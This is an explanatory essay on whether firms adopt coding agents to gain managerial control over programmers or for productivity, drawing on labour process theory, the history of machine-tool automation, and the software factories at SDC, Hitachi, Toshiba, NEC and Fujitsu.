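# Do managers automate programming to gain control, and what does that do to safety oversight?

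## What is managerial control of work, and why might a firm automate to get it?

Managerial control of work is management's power to decide what work people do, how they do it, who does it and how fast. Labour process theory, a field of sociology that grew out of Marx's economics in the 1970s, is the study of how employers turn the working time they have bought into actual work, and of the conflict this involves. Many of its writers hold that employers choose machines and methods partly to gain power over skilled staff. Researchers can now test that idea in programming, because firms can buy coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out programming tasks in several steps with little human intervention.

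Suppose only three programmers understand a firm's billing system. When they tell the finance director that a new discount scheme will take six weeks, nobody else at the firm can judge whether two would be enough. If all three ask for a raise together, they will probably get it. Then a vendor offers agents that write this sort of code. One reason for the managers to buy them is to get more or better software from the same resources (a productivity motive). The managers may also want the firm to depend less on these three people and their discretion (a control motive). Or they may want predictability, meaning low variation in the cost, time and quality of the work, and would pay for it even if average output stayed the same. The same purchase can serve all three motives, so we can't infer the motive from the purchase alone.

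The programmers' leverage in this example is neither unusual nor new. Bialski (2025), in *Computer says ‘no’*, argues from two ethnographic cases that bugs and legacy code, the old code a firm still runs on, shape how developers negotiate their tasks and assert power in dealing with managers and clients. *Letting the Computer Boys Take Over*, a history of corporate computing, describes how programmers' closeness to a powerful machine drew them into boundary disputes with a firm's traditional employees.

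### Time bought and work done

The theory starts from a distinction of Marx's that Harry Braverman (1974), in *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, made central again to the study of work. An employer buys labour power, a person's capacity to work for an agreed time, but needs labour, the work itself. The employer can estimate fairly exactly what buildings and materials will contribute, but not what a programmer will produce in a year for a fixed salary. Chris Smith, in *Rediscovery of the Labour Process*, adds that the employer can use this capacity only through the person who has it, and that person has a will, a history and opinions about the job.

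Early industrial employers tried to avoid the gap by buying finished work. Braverman describes merchants who gave out materials to people who wove cloth or made nails at home, and mine owners who contracted with gangs at the coal face. The software equivalent is a fixed-price contract for a completed module. That works if the buyer can specify the product and check it on delivery, which is hard with a billing system whose rules nobody has fully written down. Otherwise the employer has to supervise the work, measure it, or redesign it so that less depends on the worker's choices. Labour process writers call this pressure the control imperative. Qin and Cheon (2026), in *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, an overview of the theory for computing researchers, stress that it arises from the pursuit of profit and not from a desire to dominate, so even an amiable manager can have a control motive.

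A manager who does not know how long a job takes, like the finance director with the six-week estimate, cannot tell a slow worker from a hard job. Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management", met this problem at the Midvale Steel Works around 1880, when he had just become gang boss over machinists paid by the piece. The machinists had agreed to hold output to about a third of what they could have produced, which Taylor conceded was rational because employers cut the piece rate whenever output rose. Over the next two or three years, he laid men off, trained labourers to replace them (who promptly joined the slowdown), halved the newcomers' rate and fined men for broken machines until they gave in. Braverman emphasises that the lesson Taylor drew was more about knowledge than effort: the workmen's combined knowledge and skill was "certainly ten times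 as great as his own".

### Braverman's argument

Braverman, a coppersmith who later went into publishing, thought employers had found a general answer to this problem. Each step in his argument also has a respectable economic reason behind it.

Splitting a task into steps is harmless in itself. A tinsmith making a hundred funnels will cut all the pieces, then roll them all, then solder them all, because it saves time. The employer goes further and permanently assigns each step to a different person. Adam Smith attributed the gain from this to greater dexterity, less time lost between tasks and the invention of machines, which all concern productivity.

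The planning then moves to management. Taylor instructed that "all possible brain work should be removed from the shop". To do this for machinists, he counted twelve variables in cutting metal on a lathe, including the hardness of the metal, the depth of the cut and the shape of the tool, and ran at least 30,000 tests over twenty-six years to work out how they combine. The results went into a special slide rule, and machinists then followed instructions derived from the tests instead of using their own judgement. Braverman calls this the separation of conception and execution: some people plan and design the work, and others carry it out. Once management has gathered the workers' knowledge and kept it in the planning office, the office can dictate each step.

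Once workers no longer plan the work, the employer can hire cheaper people to do its separate parts. This reasoning comes from the English mathematician Charles Babbage. Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI* places his calculating engine near the start of the long argument over machines displacing human labour. Babbage pointed out in 1832 that someone who does a whole job must have the skill for its hardest part, and the employer pays for that skill even during the easy parts. By his figures, using only all-round craftsmen to make pins would more than double the labour cost, even if they worked as fast as the specialists.

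The arithmetic carries over to software. Suppose a week's work on the billing system takes 40 hours, of which eight need someone who understands the whole. If that person costs $100 an hour and someone fit only for the simple part costs $40, the undivided week costs $4,000 and the divided one $2,080. Nobody has typed any faster. (The sum leaves out the cost of explaining the simple parts and checking them afterwards, which in software can be most of the job.)

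The result is deskilling, the reorganisation of work so that it needs less skill, which makes workers cheaper and easier to replace. Taylor was candid about this aim, writing that the system would reach its full possibilities only when the machines had operators "of smaller calibre and attainments, and who are therefore cheaper". Braverman saw the same happen in data processing. Early programmers usually both designed and coded a system, but employers then split the work between systems analysts, who designed it, and coders, who after a few months' training translated the design into instructions. The sociologist Philip Kraft soon applied the argument to programmers at length.

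In a passage Smith quotes, Braverman described the organisation towards which all this tends. Its workers have no basic skill on which the enterprise depends and "no historical knowledge of the past of the enterprise", because everything is in written rules or in lists that a person or a computer can consult. Any worker can then replace another with little disruption. The billing firm lacks this arrangement. A prudent manager would want it even without seeking more control, in case one of the three fell ill.

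Employers have usually given as their reason that skilled people are scarce and should not spend their time on routine work. Braverman accepts that this is sometimes true, in wars and periods of rapid growth, but calls it "on the whole false" as a general account. That judgement is too quick for software. *Software as Labor Process*, a study of early American software workers, notes that people have often portrayed the "software crisis", the long-running complaint that projects came in late, over budget and full of faults, as a problem of programming labour, centred on an acute shortage of programmers. A firm that cannot hire a fourth billing expert at any reasonable price has a productivity reason to simplify the work, whatever else it gains. In Braverman's own account, the division of labour also gives the employer both productivity and control. If these gains normally arrive together,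 an increase in control is weak evidence that anyone was seeking it.

### Autonomy, rules and consent

Taylorism is only one way to deal with the gap between time and work, and writers after Braverman described others over much of the next decade. Andrew Friedman distinguished direct control, which supervises workers closely and minimizes their discretion, from responsible autonomy, which gives them discretion to win their initiative. In the contrast Qin and Cheon quote, direct control "treats workers as though they were machines", while responsible autonomy tries to "harness the adaptability of labour power by giving workers leeway". Under direct control, the billing programmers would work through small tickets in a fixed order, log their hours and use the prescribed tools. Under responsible autonomy, they would own the system, choose their methods and be responsible for whether customers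 got correct bills.

Friedman thought that workers' resistance and the limits of coercion pushed managers towards giving workers autonomy. Smith's chapter gives a simpler reason: rigid control is expensive and can be counterproductive, so appealing to professionals' career ambitions, creativity or sense of trust often gets more work done. A firm that depends on its programmers therefore won't necessarily automate their work. If it fears losing three of them, it can give them shares and interesting problems. Friedman (1984), in *Management Strategies, Market Conditions and the Labour Process*, also complains that writers too often assume technology alone determines how work is organised. A firm could use the same coding agent to help programmers build what they choose, or to produce a queue of changes for them to approve at a set rate.

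Richard Edwards divided managerial control into directing work, evaluating it and disciplining the worker. He asked who or what does each of these things. Qin and Cheon also summarise his account.

- **Simple control** is personal. The founder of a ten-person software company reads everyone's code, praises or scolds, and fires whom they like.
- **Technical control** lies in the equipment and the flow of work, as on an assembly line. A release system that hands out the next task, times it and blocks any code that fails a preset check does part of a supervisor's job.
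- **Bureaucratic control** works through written rules, job grades and career ladders. A programmer who wants promotion to the next grade studies the criteria and works to them, with no one standing over the desk.

Edwards associated simple control with small firms and bureaucratic control with large ones, but Smith notes that later writers find the forms together. A large software employer may well use all of them at the same time. Automation in the usual sense adds mainly to technical control. An employer uses bureaucratic control when it requires staff to use an AI tool and includes their usage figures in their appraisals.

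Michael Burawoy's correction went deeper, because it concerned why workers go along with management. Burawoy worked in a Chicago machine shop and found that the men treated their piece-rate quotas as a game, which they called "making out". Beating the quota earned them bonuses and standing, and they found the game itself satisfying. Burawoy concluded that the game produced consent, because by playing it well the workers supplied the effort management wanted and stopped questioning the terms. Burawoy thought this consent depended on conditions such as the shop's union, collective bargaining and prospects of promotion. Software teams show a similar pattern when they estimate their own two-week target, then work evenings to hit it without a manager asking them to. With coding agents, the game could become how many of them one person can keep running. Programmers' enthusiasm for a tool is therefore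 poor evidence of whether it leaves them with more or less control over their work.

### What critics say Braverman got wrong

The most common criticism of Braverman is that he treats workers as passive, losing their skills as management acts. His book reprints pages of Taylor's testimony about machinists sabotaging lathes, but the criticism is fair to his theory, in which resistance explains why managers want control but hardly affects how much they get. Programmers can resist by leaving, refusing a tool, padding an estimate or writing code only they can follow, and an account of automation has to allow that they may succeed.

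Critics also accuse Braverman of romanticising craft. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that he had already answered this in the book's introduction. He says there that he had always been "a modernizer", and admits only to nostalgia for an age "that has not yet come into being", in which workers would master scientific production as craftsmen once mastered their trades. This answers the charge that he wanted the past back, but it is a weaker defence of his picture of craft. Feminist historians and economists whose work Smith reviews showed that skilled men used their control of a trade to keep women out of it. Knowledge held by three programmers can likewise help them do good work, give them bargaining power, or stop anyone else from finding their mistakes.

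The most damaging criticism of Braverman is that he thought work changed in only one direction, toward degradation. Smith treats degradation as one tendency among several, stronger in Britain and the United States than in countries with deep apprenticeship systems such as Germany, where researchers found managers upgrading some skills while replacing others. New machines also create demand for new skills. Braverman partly recognised this in the office computer, which combined steps that separate clerks had performed and so could have undone the division of labour, but employers rebuilt the division around the machine. Firms face the same choice with coding agents. One programmer can now take a change from idea to running software, which reunites conception and execution, or a manager can write the request and leave the programmer to check the output.

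In Braverman's scheme, knowledge that leaves the workers goes to the planning office. Some writers suggest that if software does the planning, the knowledge may not go to anyone. In the Braverman issue of New Proposals (2026), a Marxist journal, Satomi Mikamoto uses examples from Japanese food manufacturing to examine what happens when AI software takes over production planning.

Workers do not necessarily gain control when their skills rise. Smith cites a review by Duncan Gallie that found strong survey evidence of rising skill, but also found that it was wrong to assume employees would gain influence at work as a result. Qin and Cheon report a study by Holm and Lorenz that found workers at every skill level lose autonomy when AI gives the orders. Deskilling and loss of control are therefore separate, and a firm could cause either without the other.

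### What safety oversight needs

That separation matters for safety oversight, the ability of people in or around an organisation to notice, judge and act on a danger in a system. Oversight requires someone who knows enough to see the danger and can raise it effectively. Braverman and the others wrote about exploitation and the quality of working life and said little about safety, but their argument bears on both conditions.

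Suppose an agent tidies the billing code and removes a check that looks redundant. One of the three programmers remembers that the check was added after a network fault charged several thousand customers twice, but nothing in the code records this. If that programmer has left, or now sees only a summary of each change, nobody will notice the danger. Braverman wrote that once planning has moved to the office, workers, and often their immediate supervisors, carry out production "more or less blindly". This can be safe if the planners understand the process, but not if they have only a specification and mistake it for that understanding.

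Now suppose the programmer is still there, sees the change and objects. Whether the objection stops the release depends partly on how much the manager needs that programmer. Qin and Cheon give the standard argument that workers lose bargaining power when they can no longer monopolise their expertise. Voice, which means speaking up to change an organisation instead of leaving it, does not depend only on bargaining power. A good manager listens to people who are easy to replace, and law or professional rules may protect them. But a programmer the firm cannot do without does not need anyone's good will to be protected. That protection also lets the programmer block a change that would make the system safer.

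Midvale shows how a contest over control can undermine the second condition. Before confronting the machinists, Taylor made the owners promise to "take my word against the word of any 20 men" in the shop. When machines began to break, the men said the foreman was driving them too hard. Taylor was sure the breakages were deliberate, and may have been correct, but he fined the men each time, "right or wrong", as he put it. A machinist whose lathe really was about to fail could not have convinced the owners.

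## How can a control motive be told apart from a productivity motive?

Control and productivity are hard to tell apart as motives because a firm profits from both. It earns more if its programmers produce more for the same pay, but also if they accept less pay, stop disputing deadlines or finish on the day they promised. In *Social Choice in Machine Design*, a history of automatic machine tools, Noble (1979) compares a machine that stops workers from holding back output to a gun in the hands of a company's union-busters. The results of both can "look the same on the balance sheet". Historians and economists have still tried to separate the motives, and much of their debate has been about the first factories.

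### Why owners built factories

Stephen Marglin's 1974 essay "What Do Bosses Do?" asked why factories had replaced the "putting-out" system, in which merchants gave out work to people at home. The usual answer was that water wheels and steam engines needed large buildings. But Marglin pointed out that some owners had put handlooms and hand-powered spinning jennies into workshops and prospered, though people used the same machines at home. Marglin, an economist, concluded that the profit came from discipline. Weavers at home could take Monday off when they earned more per piece, or keep some of the yarn, while in a workshop the owner set their hours and watched the yarn.

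Marglin called a change efficient only if it produced more output from the same inputs. If a weaver works twelve hours instead of nine and makes a third more cloth, the owner is richer, but efficiency is unchanged because the weaver has also put in a third more labour. Stopping theft by the weaver doesn't raise efficiency either, since it only transfers income from the weaver to the owner.

Landes (1986), in *What Do Bosses Really Do?*, replied to Marglin by asking why, if employers make so much money, workers don't hire the machines and expertise and make it themselves. Landes thought factories won because of powered machinery, since nothing less could have beaten the low cost of work done at home. Langlois (1999), in *The Coevolution of Technology and Organisation in the Transition to the Factory System*, agrees that factories won on efficiency but attributes more of that efficiency to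 organisation. Growing markets made it worth investing in equipment and routines whose high fixed costs paid off only at high volume. Langlois also notes that workshops were rare while putting-out flourished, which suggests that theft and shoddy work seldom cost merchants enough to justify a workshop. These arguments badly weaken Marglin's account of why the factory won, but a way of organising work can still be more profitable without being more efficient, as Marglin described.

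Berg (1988), in *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up*, criticizes both sides, partly because neither closely examines how people chose the machines' design. Richard Arkwright's water frame, which spun cotton, is the standard example of a machine that needed a mill. According to an account Berg quotes, a cottager could have turned a small version by hand, but Arkwright's partnership licensed the frame only in units of a thousand spindles, probably because cottagers would have copied it without paying. If that is right, the frame needed a mill because of a business decision, not a technical necessity. The decision was meant to control copying, and the spinners' loss of independence was a side effect.

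Clark (1994), in *Factory Discipline*, gives Marglin some support on effort. He finds that discipline succeeded mainly by making people work harder, but adds that workers "effectively hired capitalists to make them work harder", because they lacked the self-control to earn as much on their own. Clark (2003), in a teaching chapter also called *Factory Discipline*, points out that mills competed for labour. The parish of Manchester alone had 182 working cotton mills in 1838, so a worker who hated one mill's rules could walk to many others, and mills had to pay workers extra to accept rules at all. A manager can therefore impose control purely to raise output, and workers may accept it for the money. To show a control motive, we need evidence that the firm valued depending less on its workers as an end in itself.

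### Two ways to automate a machine tool

Noble studied a case better suited to telling the two motives apart, because engineers had developed two ways to automate machine tools within a few years of each other. In record-playback, which General Electric (GE) and a few smaller firms developed in 1946 and 1947, a machinist made the first part while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements. Playing back the tape produced more of the same part. In numerical control, programmers in an office turned the blueprint into a mathematical path for the cutting tool, and then into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. Record-playback needed a machinist's skill for each new part, which the designers of numerical control wanted to do without.

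Numerical control won out over record-playback, which barely reached the market. One person who saw GE demonstrate record-playback said, "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do." An engineer with a central role in both GE projects told Noble that numerical control took feeds, speeds and output out of the machinist's hands and gave them to management, "and why shouldn't we have it?" Machinists had led the biggest strike in GE's history in 1946. Remarks like these are better evidence of motive than the paperwork, since managers had to justify new equipment in economic terms whatever their other reasons for wanting it.

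But Noble concedes that the US Air Force wanted parts too complex for record-playback, and that numerical control promised larger savings on the templates and fixtures that guide a cut. The military also spent at least $62 million developing and spreading numerical control between 1949 and 1959, and paid for over 100 machines in contractors' factories. Even a manager with no interest in controlling anyone would have chosen numerical control for the money. The control motive is more plausible for simpler parts. Record-playback could cut these just as accurately without programmers or a computer, but small shops never got the chance to buy it.

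Noble later expanded the argument into a book, which the Society for the History of Technology says had a "distinctly polarized reception". In an exchange in the New York Review of Books, Kuttner and Fallows both objected to its picture of deskilling. Kuttner, the president of a Michigan tooling company, wrote that large aerospace plants, where programming and cutting were separate jobs, had fewer than 10 per cent of the installed machines. Most belonged to small job shops, where he thought they raised skill. Fallows admired the history but did not accept that automation almost inevitably oppresses workers.

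The 1979 essay's evidence on outcomes partly supports the critics. Many manufacturers put unskilled people on the new machines but soon changed their minds, because tools wore down, castings were rough and programs contained errors. Operators also turned the speed dials down to 70 or 80 per cent, much as Taylor's machinists had held back output. But managers may seek control and fail to get it, so these outcomes do not prove that they never wanted it.

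### When the saving comes out of someone's pay

Economists can now measure the gap between profit and efficiency. A rent is the part of a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) models firms that choose between workers and machines for each task, when only some tasks carry rents.

Suppose one of the three billing programmers costs the firm $150,000 a year but could earn only $100,000 elsewhere. She gets the extra $50,000 because her scarce knowledge of this billing system gives her bargaining power here, though it would be worth nothing to another employer. An agent that produces the same output costs $120,000 a year, so the firm saves $30,000 by replacing her. She loses $50,000, which leaves the two of them $20,000 worse off together. This is because the work now uses $120,000 of chips, electricity and other resources,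 when it previously used labour that could have produced $100,000 of value in another job.

The result depends on what the 50 is. If every employer would pay her 150 for her skill, her work elsewhere is worth 150, and replacing her with the agent saves 30 in real resources. The result also assumes that the agent's price equals its real cost. If 30 of the 120 were the vendor's profit, the agent would use only 90 in resources, and replacing her would be efficient after all.

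The firm's saving has two parts: the programmer's rent, which is 50, and her outside pay minus the agent's price, which is 100 − 120, or −20. The total saving is 30, and the firm buys the agent only because of the programmer's bargaining power. If the agent's price were 90, the saving would be 50 + 10, or 60, and the firm would buy the agent even if the programmer cost only 100.

Acemoglu and Restrepo prove that when new machines are equally suited to high-rent tasks, which pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere, and low-rent tasks, firms disproportionately automate the high-rent ones because doing so saves more money. Using US data for 1980 to 2016, they estimate that automation pushed workers out of jobs paying about 35 per cent more than the workers' alternatives, and that the resulting inefficiency cancelled 60 to 90 per cent of automation's productivity gains. They had to infer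 the rents from signs such as pay differences between industries for similar workers, earnings lost after layoffs and low quit rates. The data also end before coding agents existed, and the workers most exposed to automation had no college degree, so the percentages may not apply to programmers.

The manager in this model does not need to want power to automate, because the agent costs 120 and the programmer costs 150. But the model holds rents fixed. A real programmer might offer to stay for 115, which is cheaper for the firm than the agent and better for her than the other job. A firm that refused would have to want something besides this year's saving, perhaps to avoid bargaining with her again next year.

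### Paying for predictability

A firm might also want predictable costs. Suppose it can do a job by method A, which costs 60 or 120 with equal chance, or by method B, which always costs 95. A is cheaper on average, at 90. But suppose any cost above 100 brings a penalty of 20, perhaps because the firm has agreed a fixed price with its customer and must borrow to cover an overrun. The software contractor System Development Corporation sometimes agreed to fixed prices. Method A then costs 60 or 140, an average of 100, so the firm rationally picks B. It would do the same for any penalty above 10. This choice doesn't require any wish to control the programmers, and B might even leave them more freedom than A.

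A firm's output can be steady even when its workers are irregular. Clark gives figures for 120 English stocking knitters working at home in 1845. An individual's weekly output varied by about 54 per cent of its average, but the group's total varied by only 7 per cent, because one knitter's slow week offset another's busy one. Slow weeks don't cancel out this way when three programmers each look after a different part of the billing system and every release needs all three parts, so their manager has a good reason to want steadier work. Allowing more time or training a fourth person would also help, without taking discretion away from anyone. If those remedies are affordable and the manager still insists on prescribing every step, predictability is probably not the only motive.

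### Four observable tests

An outsider can rarely interview the managers as Noble did, but can observe some of what a firm does after it buys coding agents.

If a firm keeps its coding agents when output does not rise, extra output is not the reason it keeps them. The reason could still be lower cost, predictability or control, so we also need to know what each finished piece of work costs and how much that cost varies. It could also be inertia. According to Noble, firms rarely checked whether new machines had paid for themselves, since nobody wanted to document a mistake and a machine fixed to its foundation tended to stay there. We can therefore learn little from a firm keeping its agents unless its managers have seen the disappointing figures. Dropping the agents does not rule out a control motive either, because the firm may have wanted control and found it too expensive.

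It is often easier to find out whether the firm measures use or results. A firm that wants working software should judge people by working software, so counting how often they use an agent suggests an interest in how they work. Langlois treats the same change, from checking the product to supervising the process, as the essence of the factory. Mill owners supervised conduct even where output was easy to count. Clark describes an early cotton mill that fined workers for dancing, for looking through the window and for "Terrifying S. Pearson with her ugly face". But he thinks factories imposed discipline because it raised effort, and therefore output. Software is also much harder to count than cloth, and a manager may track use for a few months just to get people to try a new tool. Usage figures are stronger evidence of a control motive when the firm has a good measure of results and still appraises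 people on use.

A firm that first automates the work of its hardest-to-replace staff is probably responding in part to their bargaining power. That doesn't show that it wants control, because the cost-cutting firm in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model makes the same choice, as does a prudent firm worried that someone will fall ill. Automating junior work first is also ambiguous, because agents often can't yet do the work of the least replaceable people, so even a manager who wants control may have to start there. The informative case is a choice between two tasks that cost the same and that agents do equally well, where only one depends on an irreplaceable person. If the firm automates that task first, the immediate saving can't explain the choice, but fear of losing the person still might.

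The strongest evidence of a control motive would be a firm that rejects an equally productive and predictable design because it leaves discretion with workers. Such matches are rare. Noble came fairly close by comparing two factories with similar products and the same types of computer-controlled machines. At GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, management did not let operators edit the programs and often locked the controls, so a programming fault at night could stop a machine until morning. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, operators routinely rewrote the programs and a programmer approved the corrected version, so the machines did not require GE's rules. But Kongsberg also had a powerful union, favorable laws and operators trained in programming, so we can't infer from the comparison what GE would have gained by unlocking the controls.

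Noble also describes a company that let machinists work without foremen or a punch clock, schedule their own parts and learn some programming. Morale improved, and turnover, absenteeism and scrap fell. Management ended the experiment after a few years. The company said the union wanted to extend it to other shops and plants, and that paying the participants' bonus there too would cost too much. The union's business agent said the company was losing control over the workforce. Both explanations could be true. To weigh them, we would need to know whether the bonus cost more than the company saved on scrap and turnover.

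## What did managers want from software factories, and what did they get?

Programming is another place to look for these motives. From the late 1960s, several large firms set up software factories, which produced software using standard procedures, standard tools and a fixed division of labour. Managers at one of them later explained at length what they had wanted.

### Two proposals from 1968

R.W. Bemer, an engineer at General Electric, proposed a computer system in which programmers would write, test and run all their programs. It would supply their tools, measure productivity and quality, and keep financial records, so that "management is able to estimate from previous data". *The Software Factory*, an encyclopedia entry by Cusumano (1992), a management scholar at MIT, says Bemer wanted to reduce the variability of programmers' productivity. *Shifting Economies* (Cusumano, 1991) cites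 studies in which the best programmers were as much as 26 times as productive as the worst, so an estimate that ignored who would do the work could be badly wrong. GE left the computer business in 1970.

M.D. McIlroy of Bell Telephone Laboratories instead proposed a catalogue of standard software parts at a NATO conference on software engineering in Garmisch, Germany. Hellige (2006), in *Software Engineering Approaches*, notes that participants compared software with stages in industrial history. McIlroy (1969), in *Mass Produced Software Components*, called hardware makers the industrialists and programmers the crofters. He had no interest in mass production as such, because copying a program is trivial. In his catalogue, a sine routine might come in ten degrees of precision, two number formats, five ranges of input and three levels of protection against bad input, making 300 versions. A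 supplier could generate these from a few adjustable models, and a programmer would order the right one and use it without looking inside.

McIlroy wanted to raise productivity. Bell Labs had about 100 general-purpose computers from a dozen manufacturers, and scientists kept leaving their research to write much the same support software for each. His imagined plant would be staffed like a big software project "with the masses of coders removed", because skilled people would write programs that generated the routines. He did complain that experts specified the mundane parts of systems and "hacks" then wrote them, but his concern was the quality of the result. Another participant, d'Agapeyeff, objected that programmers might take longer to work out how to load someone else's small routine than to write their own.

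### The factory at System Development Corporation

System Development Corporation (SDC) wrote the software for SAGE, the US Air Force's first real-time air-defence system, as a nonprofit with a steady supply of government work. Cusumano's *System Development Corporation* (1988) reports that SDC gave up its nonprofit status in 1969 and then had to bid low for contracts. The price was usually fixed, so SDC lost money whenever a project ran over budget, and most did. Its staff had already shrunk from 4,300 in 1963 to 3,200, and fell to 2,000 by 1971. That year the board hired George Mueller, a former NASA associate administrator, as chief executive. In 1972 he started a research project on programming tools and called it the Software Factory.

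Jack Munson, the vice-president whom Mueller later asked to apply this research, had a couple of big programs in trouble and was spending most of his time on aeroplanes. "Management wasn't getting visibility into them," he told Cusumano. Two of the researchers, Harvey Bratman and Terry Court, explained the difficulty in a 1975 article. Managers judged progress by the amount of code written, but they could learn little from this about whether the design was complete or the code matched it. They found out during system testing, when repairs were very expensive.

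Bratman and Court listed four other problems. Developers partly reinvented their methods for each project, so nobody could predict how much time and staff it would take. Customers changed their requirements or disagreed about what they meant. Most tools helped with coding and debugging, which made up only about 20 per cent of development costs. Programmers could seldom reuse code, even when two jobs needed similar logic. The list does not include programmers' pay or bargaining power, though two employees would be unlikely to raise those subjects in a published article.

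Munson's team decided that tools were useless without an agreed way of working, so they paused tool development to write a handbook, which took a year and a half. They went through the records of old projects, interviewed the staff and wrote down what had worked. Taylor had collected machinists' knowledge in much the same way, but at SDC some of the best engineers helped to write the rules. The handbook divided every project into six phases, from planning to maintenance, and specified what each had to produce and how managers would review it.

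The factory also divided the staff. Program managers stayed at the customer's site, settled the requirements and overall design, and then sent specifications to Santa Monica. There, one group did the detailed design, a second wrote the code and a third tested it. Bratman and Court argued that each handover would give senior managers something tangible to inspect. Between handovers, managers followed a project with a program called IMPACT. They first had to work out and enter every requirement, module, activity and resource, and how these depended on one another. IMPACT then calculated a schedule, reported trends and could trace the status of related parts of the system.

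The factory opened in December 1976 with about 200 programmers and took on about ten projects. According to Munson and the company's official history, all of them finished on time and within budget. Cusumano later wrote that all but one did, the exception being a communications system for the Los Angeles police. SDC published no data from any of the projects. Ronald Atchley, who joined the factory in 1977, said nobody was then keeping accurate statistics on schedules, productivity, quality or reuse. Munson said that he had kept statistics and that the trouble began after he left, but he did not leave until 1978. The claim that the factory made projects predictable therefore rests mainly on statements by Munson, who ran it, and SDC, which owned it.

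Figures exist for one project, an air-defence system that SDC built for Morocco in 30 months at a fixed price of $3.5 million. Munson compared this with SAGE, whose programs had cost more than $100 million, and its successor, at about $30 million. But the fall from $100 million to $30 million came before the factory existed, and Munson attributed the low price in Morocco to designs and knowledge SDC carried over from earlier systems. Atchley seriously doubted that the factory reduced costs. He thought formal, independent testing had improved quality, but could not say whether the factory was the cause.

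### Why the work stopped coming

Munson moved to a higher post in 1978, and soon afterwards no new projects were going through the factory. Nobody formally closed it.

Work had always arrived unevenly. The division depended on a few large government contracts, each with its own deadline, so it could not save work for quiet months. When the specification for the police system ran a year or more late, programmers in the factory had nothing to do. SDC was used to laying people off between projects, and Munson could not persuade it to pay for spare capacity. He argued that programmers should stay on the payroll because they were like machine tools and "you don't go sell them," though the comparison sounds like Taylor.

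SDC had some 4,000 programmers in all, so it surely had enough work to keep 200 busy. Cusumano therefore puts more of the blame on the matrix organisation, in which a program manager answered for a project while other managers supervised the people building it. Nobody required program managers to use the factory. They complained about paying for two sets of managers, and had little recourse if the factory overspent. Some had lost their own staff when it opened. "They wanted to be able to touch their programmer," Atchley said. SDC had tried a matrix in 1958 and dropped it the next year after similar quarrels, but the factory's planners seem to have forgotten this.

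Munson and Atchley gave different accounts of how programmers reacted. Munson said they wanted to follow a system from beginning to end and took the word "factory" as a slur on their professionalism. Atchley remembered cartoons about it on the walls but no great resistance, and thought life had gone on as usual for most of them. If Atchley was right, the factory changed managers' work more than programmers'.

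### Hitachi, Toshiba, NEC and Fujitsu

Four Japanese computer makers kept their factories going for much longer. *Software Factories*, a later review, names Hitachi as the first company to call a software organisation a factory, in 1969, and SDC as the second. Cusumano gives the following results, all from the companies.

| Company | What it standardised | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Hitachi | Design methods, documentation, reviews and standard times for each activity | Share of projects reaching quality assurance late: over 72% in 1970, 6.9% in 1974, about 12% on average from 1975 to 1985. Defects reported by users, per computer: down 87% between 1978 and 1983–84 |
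| Toshiba | Tools, methods, small reusable modules and targets for reuse | Reused share of delivered code: 13% in 1979, 48% in 1985. Major faults found after final testing, per 1,000 lines: from 7–20 down to 0.05–0.2 in 1985 |
| NEC | Tools, methods, data collection and quality control across the group | Faults per 1,000 lines: from 1.37 to 0.41 in transmission software, and from 0.35 to 0.20 in minicomputer operating systems |
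| Fujitsu | Inspections, testing, design methods and project procedures | Defects per 1,000 lines of basic software, such as operating systems: 0.19 in 1977, 0.01 in 1985 |

The firms measured different things, and none of their figures has a comparison group. Programming methods and tools were improving at the same time, so some of the gains might have come without a factory. Even so, Hitachi's record on lateness is much better evidence of predictability than anything from SDC, because it covers fifteen years, including the years when lateness gradually rose again.

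Toshiba's figures also show that most of its extra output came from reusing existing software. Monthly output per employee rose by 125 per cent, from 1,390 lines of code in 1976 to 3,130 in 1985, counted in a unit that makes different programming languages comparable. But 48 per cent of the 1985 code was reused, which leaves about 1,630 new lines. If Toshiba reused nothing in 1976, new code per person rose by only 17 per cent. If 13 per cent of its code was already reused then, the rise was 35 per cent.

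That was possible because the jobs were similar. Toshiba's factory produced control systems for power stations and other industrial plants, and each new system could reuse parts of the previous one. Cusumano reports estimates that up to 90 per cent of the content of custom programs in Japan was repeated from one project to the next. The Japanese firms also wrote mainly for their own computers, so a tool or module that worked in one project would usually work in another.

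SDC had neither advantage. At one point its factory was working on a police system, an air-defence system, a ground telemetry system and a system for classifying intelligence, on four different machines. Programmers hardly used its library of finished software. Atchley's explanation, "It was easier to do it than to go find it," was close to d'Agapeyeff's objection of 1968. SDC did reuse a great deal when the machine and the application matched, and a later air-defence system for Thailand took almost all its code from the Moroccan one.

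The Japanese firms were also more patient than SDC, whose experiment lasted less than three years. Hitachi's first attempt at reusable components failed because nobody knew how to write them. The company then found that one set of standards would not suit both operating systems and customers' applications, and spent years writing separate ones before it invested heavily in tools.

### Control of projects and control of people

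Munson told Cusumano that his first goal was "to get control of an uncontrolled process". He would have been satisfied to finish a project on time and at a cost near SDC's bid. At that point, he said, "it wasn't a productivity issue, as such", because making software cheaper could wait until it was predictable. He clearly wanted predictability, and fixed-price contracts explain why without assuming that he wished to weaken the programmers.

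Control of a project, which means knowing how far it has got and being able to change its course, is different from control of people, which means deciding how they work and being able to do without any one of them. But a manager who wants to control a project usually has to take some control of the people too, because nobody can inspect a program's finished design unless the programmers finish one before they code.

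The motives of control and output were hardest to tell apart in Japan. Hitachi's standard times resembled Frederick Taylor's, although the company wanted to raise average skill and did not try to prescribe every step. Toshiba required programmers to deposit a certain number of reusable modules, appraised them on whether they met their reuse targets, and used software to report individual shortfalls to managers. One test for a control motive is whether a firm measures conduct rather than results, and Toshiba's system looks suspicious by that test. But reuse was also the main source of Toshiba's gains, so a manager interested only in output would have had good reason to count it.

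Program managers at SDC had the most to lose from the software factory because they had to hand over their programmers. They turned away from it, partly to keep their own discretion, even though its head said it delivered on time. Labour process theory describes control passing from workers to management, but at SDC senior managers tried and failed to take control from middle managers.

There is better evidence that factories were meant to reduce dependence on skilled staff. In *The Process Spectrum in Software Development*, Cusumano (1989) lists several reasons for managers to structure the work, including shortages of skilled people, tight budgets and the need for others to maintain a program later. Cusumano also says a structured process lets managers reduce skill requirements. The factories hired mainly graduates untrained in software and taught them the standard methods. They did not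 deskill the work completely, since most projects still needed technical ability and thought.

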